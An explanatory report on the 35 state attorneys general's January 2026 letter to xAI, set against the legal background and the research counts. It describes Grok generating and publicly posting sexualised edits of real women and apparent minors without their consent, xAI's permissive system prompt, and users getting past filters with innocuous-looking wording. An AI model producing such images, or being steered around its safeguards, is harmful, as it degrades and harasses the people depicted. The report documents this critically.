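# The 35 attorneys general's letter to xAI over Grok's sexual images (January 2026)

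## What happened, and the terms and laws involved

On 23 January 2026, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, territories and the District of Columbia, wrote to the AI company xAI about sexual images that its chatbot, Grok, had made of real people without their consent. The attorneys general of Connecticut, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Utah led the group. They asked how xAI would make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, remove what it had already produced, act against the users who had created it, and let people on the social network X decide whether Grok could edit their content. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Demands Action from xAI* (2026), users had been prompting Grok for weeks to "undress" women and children, and the resulting images were publicly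 available.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, bought X in March 2025, so one company owned both the chatbot and the network where its pictures circulated. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in turn on 2 February 2026, ten days after the letter, and the business has since changed its name to SpaceXAI (in July) and then to SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI (in October).

### What an attorney general can do

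A state attorney general advises the state's agencies, represents them in court, and also acts for the public. According to *Powers and Duties*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, attorneys general in every state handle civil enforcement. Their power to prosecute crimes varies much more. The association says attorneys general in states such as Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island can prosecute any state crime. In most other states their power is narrower, and local prosecutors bring most of the charges. The Washington State Attorney General, for instance, prosecutes elder abuse and Medicaid fraud.

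State attorneys general usually act against companies under consumer protection law. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a law-school text, explains that every state and the District of Columbia has authorised its attorney general to sue over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Offices in different states often work on such cases together. Before suing, an attorney general can investigate by issuing a subpoena called a civil investigative demand. Many can use the same authority to require sworn statements and written answers. Kelley Drye's *State Attorney General Civil Investigative Demands*, a law firm's advice to businesses, warns that ignoring a demand "can have serious consequences".

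A joint letter is a public demand, and a company breaks no law by leaving it unanswered. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* described the January letter as a use of the "power of the pen and press" and noted that most of the states behind it had announced no formal investigation. The pressure comes from what the signatories might do next. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, said they were "prepared to pursue all available legal remedies" if the abuse continued. A letter also makes it harder for a company to argue later that it did not know about the abuse.

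California did not sign the joint letter, but it had already gone further on its own. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in mid-January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes that letter as a demand to stop conduct that violates the state's civil laws. The demand accuses xAI of breaking the law but is not a court order.

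### Four terms, and why the counts need care

A nonconsensual intimate image (NCII) is a nude, sexual or sexually revealing image of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The term covers both leaked private photographs and fabricated ones. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a minor. US federal law and many state laws prohibit it, in many cases even when AI produced it. A nudify tool is software that alters a photograph of a clothed person to make the person appear undressed.

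Researchers who tried to measure Grok's output mostly counted sexualised images, a broad category that includes pictures of people in underwear or bikinis. The North Carolina Department of Justice, in *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), repeated a New York Times finding that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 41 percent of them "sexualized images of women". The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) gives a figure of about 6,700 "sexually suggestive" images an hour over one day.

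Neither number measures how many images were NCII, let alone how many were illegal. Someone who sorts pictures by how they look cannot tell whether the person shown agreed to the edit, and cannot always tell whether that person exists. A picture that puts a woman in a bikini against her will may also humiliate her without meeting the legal definition of an intimate image. Michigan defines "intimate parts" as the genitals, the anus or a woman's nipple, so an ordinary bikini edit probably falls outside the state's deepfake law. Washington's definition is somewhat wider because it also covers body parts visible through clothing that is "less than opaque". Eight US senators had this gap in mind when they wrote to X and other AI companies on 13 January. They asked specifically about non-consensual "bikini" and "non-nude" images, according to the National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns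 About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026).

The attorneys general described images of children "in minimal clothing or sexual situations". Some such images are CSAM under any statute, but others may not be, depending on what the picture shows and which law applies. A total for images of children in minimal clothing is therefore not a total for CSAM.

### Federal law in January 2026

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created a set of crimes and required platforms to remove images. The criminal provisions took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty.

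The criminal part makes it an offence knowingly to publish certain intimate images online. For pictures that software has created or altered, Congress used the term "digital forgery", and it set a test of realism: a reasonable person, looking at the whole image, could not distinguish it from an authentic one. Where the person shown is an adult, a prosecutor must also prove that

- the person did not consent to publication;
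- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the picture is not a matter of public concern; and
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause it, which includes psychological, financial and reputational harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the person depicted is a minor, the prosecutor does not have to prove any of those four points and must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is then three years. Threatening to publish a digital forgery is a separate crime. The new offences do not cover images that already count as child pornography under older federal statutes, which prosecutors can still use.

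These provisions concern publishing, so a person who makes a forgery and keeps it commits no offence under the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a briefing by lawyers who work for Congress, noted that the Act does not define "publish", so a court might not apply the word to an image sent privately to one other person. The @Grok account on X answered users' posts in public, at first with edited images as well as text. If a user asked for a picture and @Grok posted it, a court would have to decide whether the user, the company or both had knowingly published it, because the Act has no rule for that case.

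The removal duty applies to a "covered platform", generally a website or app that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for user posts. X clearly fits that description. Grok's separate website and app fit less clearly, because a chatbot is not plainly a forum. To request removal, the person in the image or an authorised representative sends a signed written request that identifies the image, states in good faith that it is not consensual and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable if the image later turns out to have been lawful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and can treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice.

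Two doubts about this part of the law bear directly on Grok. The first is whether platforms must remove AI-made images at all. Congress distinguished "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries" in the criminal provisions but used only the first phrase in the removal provisions. The Congressional Research Service thought a court could conclude from this that platforms need not remove AI-made images. It also set out the opposite reading, which seems more natural because Congress defined a digital forgery as an intimate visual depiction made by technological means, so the broader phrase already includes it. The second doubt is how the removal duty fits with Section 230, the federal provision that shields online services from much liability for content supplied by others. Congress did not say, and companies have raised Section 230 against FTC claims before, with mixed results.

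Congress gave state attorneys general no role in enforcing the Act. Federal prosecutors enforce its criminal provisions, and the FTC enforces its removal requirement. That requirement was also not yet in force on 23 January 2026; it took effect on 19 May, the National Law Review (2026) reported. The attorneys general could therefore only urge xAI to honour removal requests early. To compel xAI to act, they had to rely on their own states' laws.

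### State laws on deepfakes and AI-made CSAM

When Michigan passed a law on deepfakes in August 2025, it joined 47 other states that already had one (Cole, 2025, *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*). Deepfakes are realistic fabricated images or recordings of a person. The state laws vary considerably in what they forbid and whom they apply to.

Michigan's *Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act* (2025) is among the broader state laws because it covers making a sexual deepfake as well as sharing it. A person who intentionally does either, and who knew or should have known that it would harm the person depicted, faces up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to three years in aggravated cases, such as posting the deepfake on a website, seeking to profit from it or running an app for the purpose. Victims can also sue for damages, any profit the offender made and an order to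 stop.

Washington's offence concerning adults is narrower, because it covers disclosing a fabricated intimate image but not making one. A first conviction is a gross misdemeanour, punishable by up to 364 days in jail, and later ones are felonies. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report SHB 1999* (2024) records that both chambers passed the measure with no votes against. The law also extended the state's existing CSAM offences, which include dealing in, possessing and intentionally viewing the material, to fabricated depictions of an identifiable minor. The prosecutor must establish who the child is, so the extension does not cover a picture of a child who does not exist.

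Maryland law makes it a crime to create or distribute nonconsensual sexual imagery or CSAM, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026).

Legislators wrote these laws mainly with individual offenders in mind, and it is much less clear how they apply to the company whose software made the image. Washington exempts online services from the disclosure offence "in regards to content provided by another person". A Grok user provides the request and often the original photograph, but Grok generates the altered image, so xAI would have to persuade a court that the image still came from someone else. Michigan has a similar exemption for online services. It also exempts the technology's developers from liability under its deepfake law if they did not design, market or deploy the tool for making nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and their terms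 of service prohibit explicit deepfakes. The way a company advertised its image generator can therefore affect its liability, which gives some weight to the attorneys general's remark that Grok's ability to make NCII "appears to be a feature, not a bug". They said that Grok's outputs may violate state and federal law, but did not assert that xAI had broken any particular statute.

### The earlier letters

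xAI had heard from many of the same officials twice in the preceding five months. On 25 August 2025 the attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions wrote to thirteen companies, among them xAI, OpenAI, Google and Meta, in a letter that the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published. The occasion was the disclosure of internal Meta documents that had approved chatbots' romantic role-play with children. The signatories told all thirteen that conduct unlawful for a human is "not excusable simply because it is done by a machine", and that companies which knowingly harmed children would answer for it.

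Forty-seven attorneys general sent a separate pair of letters about deepfakes that month, one to search engines (Google, Microsoft and Yahoo) and one to payment companies including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. xAI was not among the named recipients. The letters are dated 22 August in the National Association of Attorneys General's records (2025), four days before the association announced them. The attorneys general asked the search companies to steer people away from NCII and the tools for making it, much as they already did with searches about suicide or bomb-making. PhillyVoice's *Pennsylvania and New Jersey press tech companies to crack down* (2025) lists "undress apps" as one of the searches they wanted limited or redirected. The association said payment companies should refuse service to sellers of such tools and content. The plan assumed that nudify tools were obscure products that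 customers had to find and pay for separately, so it could do little about an image editor inside a large social network.

The third approach came on 9 December 2025, when state attorneys general (2025) wrote again to the same thirteen companies about chatbots that flatter users, feed their delusions or hold harmful conversations with children. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) puts the number of signatories at 42. (Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* misdates the letter to December 2023; the letter is dated 2025 and quotes the one from August 2025.) The attorneys general asked for sixteen changes, among them safety tests before release, recall procedures and independent audits. They also named the kinds of state law they might rely on: duties to warn of risks and not to market defective products,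 bans on unfair and deceptive practices, protections for children's privacy, and criminal codes. They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes, the same day California sent xAI its cease-and-desist letter over Grok's images.

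## How Grok's image tools were built and marketed, 2024 to December 2025

xAI released Grok in November 2023 without image tools and added them in August 2024 with Grok-2. At first, another company's model generated the images, and the feature worked only inside X. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law, gives dates for the later changes. In December 2024, xAI replaced the outside model with its own, Aurora, and brought image generation to the separate Grok website and app. In March 2025, it extended the feature to the @Grok account, so users could request a picture in a public thread by describing it. About a month later, @Grok could also edit existing photographs.

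Editing made it much easier to target private people, because an editing tool starts from a photograph of the person. A model working only from a written description can produce a likeness of a film star, whose face probably appears many times in its training data, but not of a private X user.

There were now three ways to use Grok's image tools, and they differed in who saw the result:

| Route | Operator | Who could see the picture |
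|---|---|---|
| @Grok account on X | xAI | Everyone, by default, if the request was in a public thread |
| Grok chat inside X | X Corp. | The user, and anyone to whom the user sent a link |
| Grok website and app | xAI | The user, and anyone to whom the user sent a link |

### The first reports, May and June 2025

Users were misusing the editing feature within weeks. Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, reported on 6 May that people were using Grok to undress women in photographs the women had posted themselves. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had alerted Maiberg's outlet, 404 Media. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* describes an exchange in which Grok replaced a woman's clothes with underwear and posted the picture in the same thread. Grok began to refuse such requests after 404 Media's report,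 which suggests that xAI could block at least the most plainly worded ones when it wanted to.

The practice continued despite the refusals. Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* described users who tagged Grok under women's selfies and asked for edits that were sexual in effect but mentioned no nudity, so a rule against undressing people would not have covered them. By X's count, 25 million people saw a screenshot of one such exchange. A journalist at Glamour found in June that a user had done the same with her photograph, according to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), a consumer protection lawsuit against xAI, X and SpaceX.

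### Grok Imagine, spicy mode and the edit button

In July 2025 xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable in an edited picture. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada says xAI used the new model for all three routes. The City of Baltimore says xAI launched Grok Imagine on 4 August and made it free to everyone about three days later. The July date may refer to the model and the August date to the product of the same name.

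Grok Imagine could also animate a picture into a clip of up to 15 seconds, and its "spicy" mode let users generate sexually explicit images and video. On 5 August, a journalist at The Verge reported that the tool had produced partly nude videos of the singer Taylor Swift without any request for nudity.

Ten days later, fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America asked for an official investigation of Grok Imagine. The Federation's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) recalled the complaint. It quoted an xAI employee as saying that the product could "do nudity" and "create realistic videos of humans". According to the Federation, the feature was then part of a standalone app that made it somewhat harder to use real photographs.

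xAI made other people's photographs much easier to edit on 23 and 24 December 2025, when it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other users. The button opened Grok's website, where users could have Grok edit the picture, then download the result or post it on X. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Virginia says in its November 2026 lawsuit that image generation and editing reached all users in December 2025. @Grok had been editing photographs since the spring, but the button showed the option to people who might never have thought of tagging a chatbot.

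The City of Baltimore puts the turning point earlier. It alleges that the output of nonconsensual images "exploded" after xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, and it says that version had better image tools. The claim about image tools is doubtful. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's account of the model's tests and safeguards, presents the release as an improvement in dialogue and mentions no change to image generation. The Canadian timeline also lists no new image feature between July and 23 December.

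### What happened when a user tagged @Grok

If a woman posts a photograph of herself on X, another user, even a stranger, can reply, tag @Grok and describe how the picture should look. The user doesn't need to upload the photograph because it is already in the thread.

Grok's software then reads the request together with the photograph. Grok is a language model joined to other components that handle images, sound and video. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 through its cloud service, lists text and images as that model's inputs but only text as its output, so a separate model has to draw the picture. Unless the language model refuses, the photograph and the instruction go to the image-editing model. That model generates a new picture that keeps the face and setting but invents the rest of the body to fit the instruction, because the photograph doesn't show what is under her clothes. The fabricated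 picture can look like a real photograph of her.

@Grok then posts the picture as a reply in the same thread. The user who requested it cannot preview it before @Grok publishes it, and nobody asks the woman's permission. Because the reply is under her own post, X notifies her, and Lawfare describes each notification as a new instance of harassment. Anyone reading the thread, including her followers, can also see the picture.

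With a separate nudify app, a user still had to download the picture and share it somewhere. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, argued in Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* that Grok put the whole process in one place and let an abuser be sure the victim would see the result. With the "Edit Image" button, however, the picture came back to the user, who chose whether to post it.

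### Where safeguards can sit, and which ones xAI had

A developer can first limit nudity by leaving nude pictures out of the training data. A model trained on few of them draws nudity badly for any user, which also rules out a product like spicy mode. xAI wrote in the Grok 4.1 card that it filtered training data for "quality and safety", but the card covers the language model and does not describe how xAI chose the pictures for its image model.

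A filter can also screen what a user asks for before the model acts on it. The same card lists filters for several kinds of request, including CSAM, but does not mention one for nonconsensual sexual images of adults. It gives test results only for the biology and chemistry filters, not the CSAM filter, and reports no tests of image generation. The biology filter missed 3 percent of direct requests and 20 percent of those to which testers had added text meant to defeat it.

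Filters on requests are especially weak for image editing, because the words may seem harmless without the photograph they refer to. A filter on finished images can estimate whether the person shown is nude or looks like a child, however the user phrased the request. The Grok 4.1 card mentions no such filter, though xAI may still have had one. Pfefferkorn told PBS that outsiders like her could not see Grok's internal safety systems, and that effective safeguards are difficult to build even for a company acting in good faith.

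No filter can detect whether a person in an image consented, so a company that wants to prevent nonconsensual images has to check consent another way or refuse a whole category of requests, such as any edit that puts a real person in revealing clothes. xAI and X told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had no process for obtaining the consent of people in deepfakes.

The companies had clear written rules for users, but penalties for breaking them come last, after the harm. xAI's acceptable use policy, in force since 2 January 2025, prohibited depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner" and sexualising children. X's rules allowed adult nudity only if it was "consensually produced and distributed". According to the City of Baltimore, Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, told the US Senate in January 2024 that the ban on child sexual exploitation could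 cover computer-generated images and that X was taking "aggressive action" against users who broke it. But X wrote its rules for people who post, and xAI operated the account that posted Grok's edits. Suspending a user who requested an edit would not stop that account from fulfilling other users' requests.

xAI and X later told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had got round their safeguards in late December with innocuous-looking wording. Some users probably did. Yet an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) found that Grok was still granting quite plainly worded requests on 6 January, so disguised wording cannot be the whole explanation.

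### The instruction to "assume good intent"

Developers also steer a model with a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the user's message. xAI publishes some of its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and says they cover "our Grok chat assistant and the `@grok` bot on X". According to Virginia's complaint, xAI instructed Grok in published prompt materials to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is under age.

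Both phrases appear in *Safety Instructions*, a copy of a Grok prompt that the GitHub user pre63 posted and last changed on 9 December 2025. The full instruction is "Assume good intent and don't make worst-case assumptions without evidence". The prompt also includes instructions to treat users as adults, not to lecture them, and not to enforce any content policies beyond those listed. It places "no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes". It forbids help with CSAM, "including any fictional depictions", and includes a warning about attempts to override the model's rules.

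The list of forbidden activities includes hacking and chemical weapons but not sexual images of real adults made without their consent. xAI's policy for users banned pornographic likenesses of real people, but these instructions to the model did not mention them and barred it from adding further rules. The model was to refuse when a user showed "clear intent" to do something on the list. A request to change a woman's clothes does not show whether she agreed, so a model following these instructions had little reason to refuse it.

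The wording is defensible in a text chatbot, because people often call adult women "girls", and a model that always treated the word as a sign of a crime would refuse many harmless questions. The same assumption is far riskier in an image editor, where a mistake about age or consent produces a picture of a real person.

It is less certain that this text governed the pictures on X. The copy is written for Grok 4 and lists Grok's website, X and the mobile apps as places to use it. It states that Grok 4 can edit images when a user asks, so it could affect whether a request went through, but it instructs the language model, not the model that generated the images. It also does not mention the @Grok account, which may have run on different instructions. Published prompts were not always the ones in use. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, the programmer Simon Willison noticed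 that a line xAI blamed for the episode was missing from the history of its published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand.

xAI's own tests suggest that such instructions made a real difference. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model refused "far more harmful requests" when the system prompt included the refusal policy, and that it then refused only those with clear intent to cause harm. With xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company said that it attached a fixed reminder of its safety policy for outside developers who used the model. So xAI had reason to know that what it left out of the instructions could matter as much as what it put in.

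### How xAI advertised permissiveness

xAI sold Grok from the beginning as a chatbot with fewer inhibitions than its rivals. It promised that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", a line that Virginia's complaint quotes. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) adds that the companies promoted Grok's "rebellious streak", which Virginia treats as a sign that executives knew the tool could make illegal images. The slogans are weak evidence for that if they date from Grok's launch, because Grok could not make any images then. Spicy mode is much stronger evidence of what xAI intended to allow, since the company built the setting for explicit pictures and gave it a name that advertised them.

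By then sexual content was part of the product. Business Insider described a flirtatious female avatar that undressed on command and a chatbot with "sexy" and "unhinged" modes, and reported that some xAI workers had come across AI-generated CSAM in their work. Pfefferkorn told the outlet that a company with no hard line against unpleasant material faces "a more complex problem with more gray areas". A company that allows adult nudity must judge whether the person in each picture is real, is an adult and has agreed, whereas a ban on all nudity only requires judging whether the picture contains any.

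The City of Baltimore alleges that the companies' marketing promised that spicy mode would not accept photographs of real people and strictly prohibited deepfakes. The complaint quotes these promises from grok-imagine.art, a website that is not on xAI's own domain. Unless the city can show that xAI ran or approved the site, the promises are not evidence of what xAI told its customers.

xAI explained its permissiveness mainly as a wish not to refuse too much. The Grok 4.1 card says that the company wanted to turn down requests with a clear intent to break the law "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, repeats the idea in its "basic refusal policy", which covers requests that show clear criminal intent and risk severe harm to others. In the Canadian investigation, xAI and X argued that people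 used the image tools for "personal" and "artistic" purposes and that users bore the main responsibility for what they made. These are arguments for letting adults decide what they ask for and look at. They do not explain why a user should be able to decide for the person in the photograph.

Musk gave the editing feature its most prominent advertisement on 31 December, the date on xAI's framework, when he shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, along with one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Interest in Grok's image editing "exploded" that day, according to a New York Times article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The City of Baltimore calls the post an endorsement of sexualised edits of real people. Musk could consent to a joke about himself, and the post does not show that he knew what other users were doing to strangers.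 But his companies told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had begun investigating nonconsensual sexual images on 28 December, three days before the post.

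## How many sexualised images Grok made: the counts of December 2025 and January 2026

The @Grok account posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before 31 December 2025, when Musk shared the picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days starting on the 31st, it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. Both totals come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X.

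Counting the sexualised images among them is harder, because someone has to decide what each picture shows. Several outside groups tried, but had to rely on the public posts they could gather. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, the research group AlgorithmWatch says X blocked the group's work on AI-made sexual images.

### How the trend spread

Requests to undress people grew throughout December, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a Paris nonprofit that studies online platforms. On 28 December, a few days after the "Edit Image" button appeared, @Grok posted a picture of two young girls in sexualised clothing. The account later posted an apology in which the chatbot guessed that the girls were 12 to 16, and some reports treated this as an admission. But Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points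 out that a user had asked Grok to write the apology and that xAI itself had said nothing.

The steepest rise came at New Year. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), published on 2 January, judged that the mass requests had begun in the previous couple of days. Musk's post, the new button and @Grok's public replies probably all contributed. Because the replies were public, anyone who came across one of the pictures could see how to ask for another.

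About half of the pictures that AI Forensics sampled from the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing. On 13 and 14 January, after X had begun to restrict the feature, the share was below 10 percent.

### What the people depicted said

Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress with her cat just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed it would refuse, but it produced the images. When she objected on X, other users asked for more explicit versions. She told Reuters that she felt shame "for a body that is not even mine".

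Other women found that complaining made things worse or changed nothing. An influencer known as BBJess said the pictures of her became more extreme after she criticised them, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Maddie, a 23-year-old student, woke on New Year's Day to find that two strangers had altered a photograph of her with her boyfriend. She and her friends reported the pictures to X but never received a reply, and the pictures were still up when Bloomberg published its story. Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, said some users treated her work as permission. Blocking Grok and posting a public refusal did not help. She could not leave X because her income depended on it.

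Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026) reports that Samantha Smith told the BBC she felt "dehumanised". Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said users had made sexualised pictures from her photographs, including one from her childhood. She sued xAI on 15 January.

Yukari and Maddie both described bikini pictures, which a count limited to nudity would exclude. Researchers therefore had good reason to use a broad category, though it makes their totals harder to interpret.

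### The first samples

For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images on 2 January, without filtering them by content. @Grok had posted them between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. Bouchaud then used Google's Gemini model to identify which images showed people and to classify each person's apparent age and gender and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini.

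Bouchaud's main finding is that 53 percent of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. (The detailed figures give nearer 52 percent, since 94 percent of the images contained a person and 55 percent of those showed minimal attire.) A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions.

Gemini classified 2 percent of the images, or about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. That group can include 18-year-olds, who are adults, and it includes people in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud reviewed these images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, 0.15 percent of the sample. AI Forensics' later brief describes the 2 percent as people who looked "under 18", though a footnote adds that they were not necessarily in minimal attire.

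The attorneys general used this sample in their letter. According to The Daily Campus' *Attorney General Tong leads bipartisan action against AI chatbot Grok* (2026), they wrote that over half of the images showed people, "even those appearing to be children", in minimal attire. People who appear to be children account for well under 1 percent of that half.

Reuters reporters reviewed public posts to @Grok for ten minutes around midday, US Eastern time, on 2 January and counted 102 requests to edit photographs so that the people in them appeared to be wearing bikinis. Most of the targets were young women. Grok complied fully with at least 21 requests and partly with seven more, so just over a quarter are known to have worked at least in part.

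At that pace, Grok would have made fewer than 200 such pictures an hour, far below every later estimate. But the reporters looked for one kind of edit over a very short period, and Reuters said it could not determine the full scale. The review is more useful for showing that counting requests does not give the number of images made.

In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience reported that more than half of the requests it collected contained similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade people. It argued that platforms could detect and block such phrases without much effect on other users.

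### The estimates in the millions

The two largest estimates appeared on 22 January, the day before the attorneys general wrote to xAI. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and the other to decide whether a picture was sexual. They then checked a selection by hand. They found that at least 41 percent of the images were probably sexualised pictures of women, a share that North Carolina's attorney general quoted the next day. That share of the 4.4 million images posted from 31 December to 8 January is 1.8 million. The reporters called the estimate conservative.

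The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. The Center, a nonprofit that researches and campaigns against online hate, based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images it says Grok posted publicly on X. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center counted as sexualised any photorealistic pictures of a person in a sexual position or situation, pictures that depict sexual fluids, and pictures of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.

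The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's table, which lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65 percent, and 101 that probably showed children. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, so the 101 scale up to an estimated 23,338. Because 101 is a small count, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, even if the Center judged every age correctly.

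The table describes the analysis as "AI-assisted", but South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a spokesperson as saying the sample was "manually reviewed". Both could be true if staff checked the software's results.

Reports also differ on the dates. The Center's page gives an 11-day period, and Conger and colleagues date it from 29 December to 8 January, which is 11 days counting both ends. Engadget gives 9 January as the end date. Some coverage mentions eight days, perhaps through confusion with AI Forensics' eight-day sample. The Center's published rate of 190 images a minute confirms the 11-day period, since 3 million images over eight days would be about 260 a minute.

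Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026. Given this dispute, readers may want independent confirmation of the Center's figures, and two other analyses provide it for images of women. Almost 2 million of the Center's 3 million images showed women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. That is about 43 percent of everything @Grok posted in the period, compared with 41 percent in the Times analysis. Bouchaud's figures, for an earlier week, also work out at 43 percent. The three teams got similar results from different samples and somewhat different definitions, so it is fairly safe to say that about two in five of @Grok's pictures were sexualised images of women. The Times counted only women, which explains most of the gap between its 1.8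 million images and the Center's 3 million.

### Why the hourly figures differ

Three million images over 11 days is about 11,400 an hour. The Illinois Attorney General quoted a much lower figure, about 6,700 an hour, from Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes and social media. Oh analysed the images that @Grok posted during 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted those she identified as "sexually suggestive or nudifying". She calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualised.

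| Estimate | Period | All images per hour | Sexualised images per hour | Sexualised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues (women only) | 31 December to 8 January | 20,400 | 8,300 | 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 17,500 | 11,400 | 65% |
| Oh | 5 to 6 January | 7,900 | 6,700 | 85% |

Oh classed a larger share of the images as sexualised than the Center did, so a stricter definition is unlikely to explain her lower figure. Applying the Center's share would lower her figure to about 5,100 an hour and widen the gap.

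The choice of day does not explain much either. The Center's average includes 29 and 30 December, when @Grok was posting far less, so the busiest days must have been well above 11,400 an hour. Oh's day was probably one of the busy ones. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the previous four days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, although he did not mention the images. Extrapolation adds little error, because a random sample of 20,000 should put the Center's 65 percent within one percentage point of the true share, or about 46,000 of the 4.6 million images.

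The counts differ in the total number of images. The Center's 4.6 million fits well with the 4.4 million that the Times counted over nine of the same 11 days, whereas Oh's figures imply less than half as many images an hour. The most likely explanation is that she captured only part of what @Grok posted. Bloomberg did not explain how she collected the images, and some posts did not stay up for long. Most of the requests that Reuters tallied had disappeared within 90 minutes. If so, the 6,700 an hour that the attorneys general quoted is an underestimate. The larger totals may also be too high, for instance if the Center and the Times both counted some images twice.

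Oh's work is also the source of a widely repeated claim that Grok produced 84 times as many such images as the five leading deepfake websites together. Bloomberg wrote that the other top five sites "averaged 79 new AI undressing images per hour", and Grok's 6,700 an hour is about 85 times that. The wording doesn't make clear whether 79 is the total for all five sites or the average for each. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* and TechSpot both treated it as the combined total. If it is the average for each site, the five together produced 395 an hour and Grok about 17 times as many, so "at least 17 times" is the safer claim.

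Even that compares different things. Oh's figure for Grok includes suggestive pictures, while the figure for the other sites covers "undressing images".

Conger and colleagues compared Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people. The forum held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok's output was far larger, but much of it was bikini pictures, so the comparison is of volume, not severity.

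### Grok's own website and app

All of these estimates leave out what people made on Grok's website and app. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* describes about 1,200 links that users had shared from there, around 800 of which still led to images or videos. Bouchaud reviewed this material, which included full nudity, sexual violence and sexual videos of real celebrities, all much more explicit than the pictures on X. Bouchaud judged that almost a tenth of it showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity.

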